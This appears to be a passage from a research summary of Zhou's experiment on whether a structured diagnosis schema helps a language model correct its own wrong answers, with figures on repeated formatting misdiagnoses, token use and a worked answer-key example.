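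With the schema, the model diagnosed 96 of its 100 first mistakes as formatting errors, and on 58 questions it repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of tries. Every diagnosis conformed to the schema. The temperature was 0.1, so if the new rule didn't help, there was little randomness to produce a different answer.

With the schema, the model used an average of 2,850 tokens of reasoning on questions that both versions solved and 4,006 on those that only the free version solved. Zhou interprets the extra tokens as a sign that the format overloaded the model, but the model also uses up all its tries on any question it never solves, which could account for some of the difference.

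Sometimes formatting really was the problem. For a question about how many centuries some dwellings were built over, the answer key had "three centuries". The model answered "Three", which the strict scoring rejected. In its free diagnosis, it correctly noted that the number was right and the wording was wrong, but it then answered "Three" again. With the schema, it wrote a rule giving the exact words to use, and its next answer passed.

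The model also received more help than in true intrinsic correction, because the system checked each answer against the answer key and reported errors to the model. The model usually detected that it had made a mistake but misidentified the cause. Zhou suggests temporarily lifting the constraint when the model repeats a correction that has already failed.
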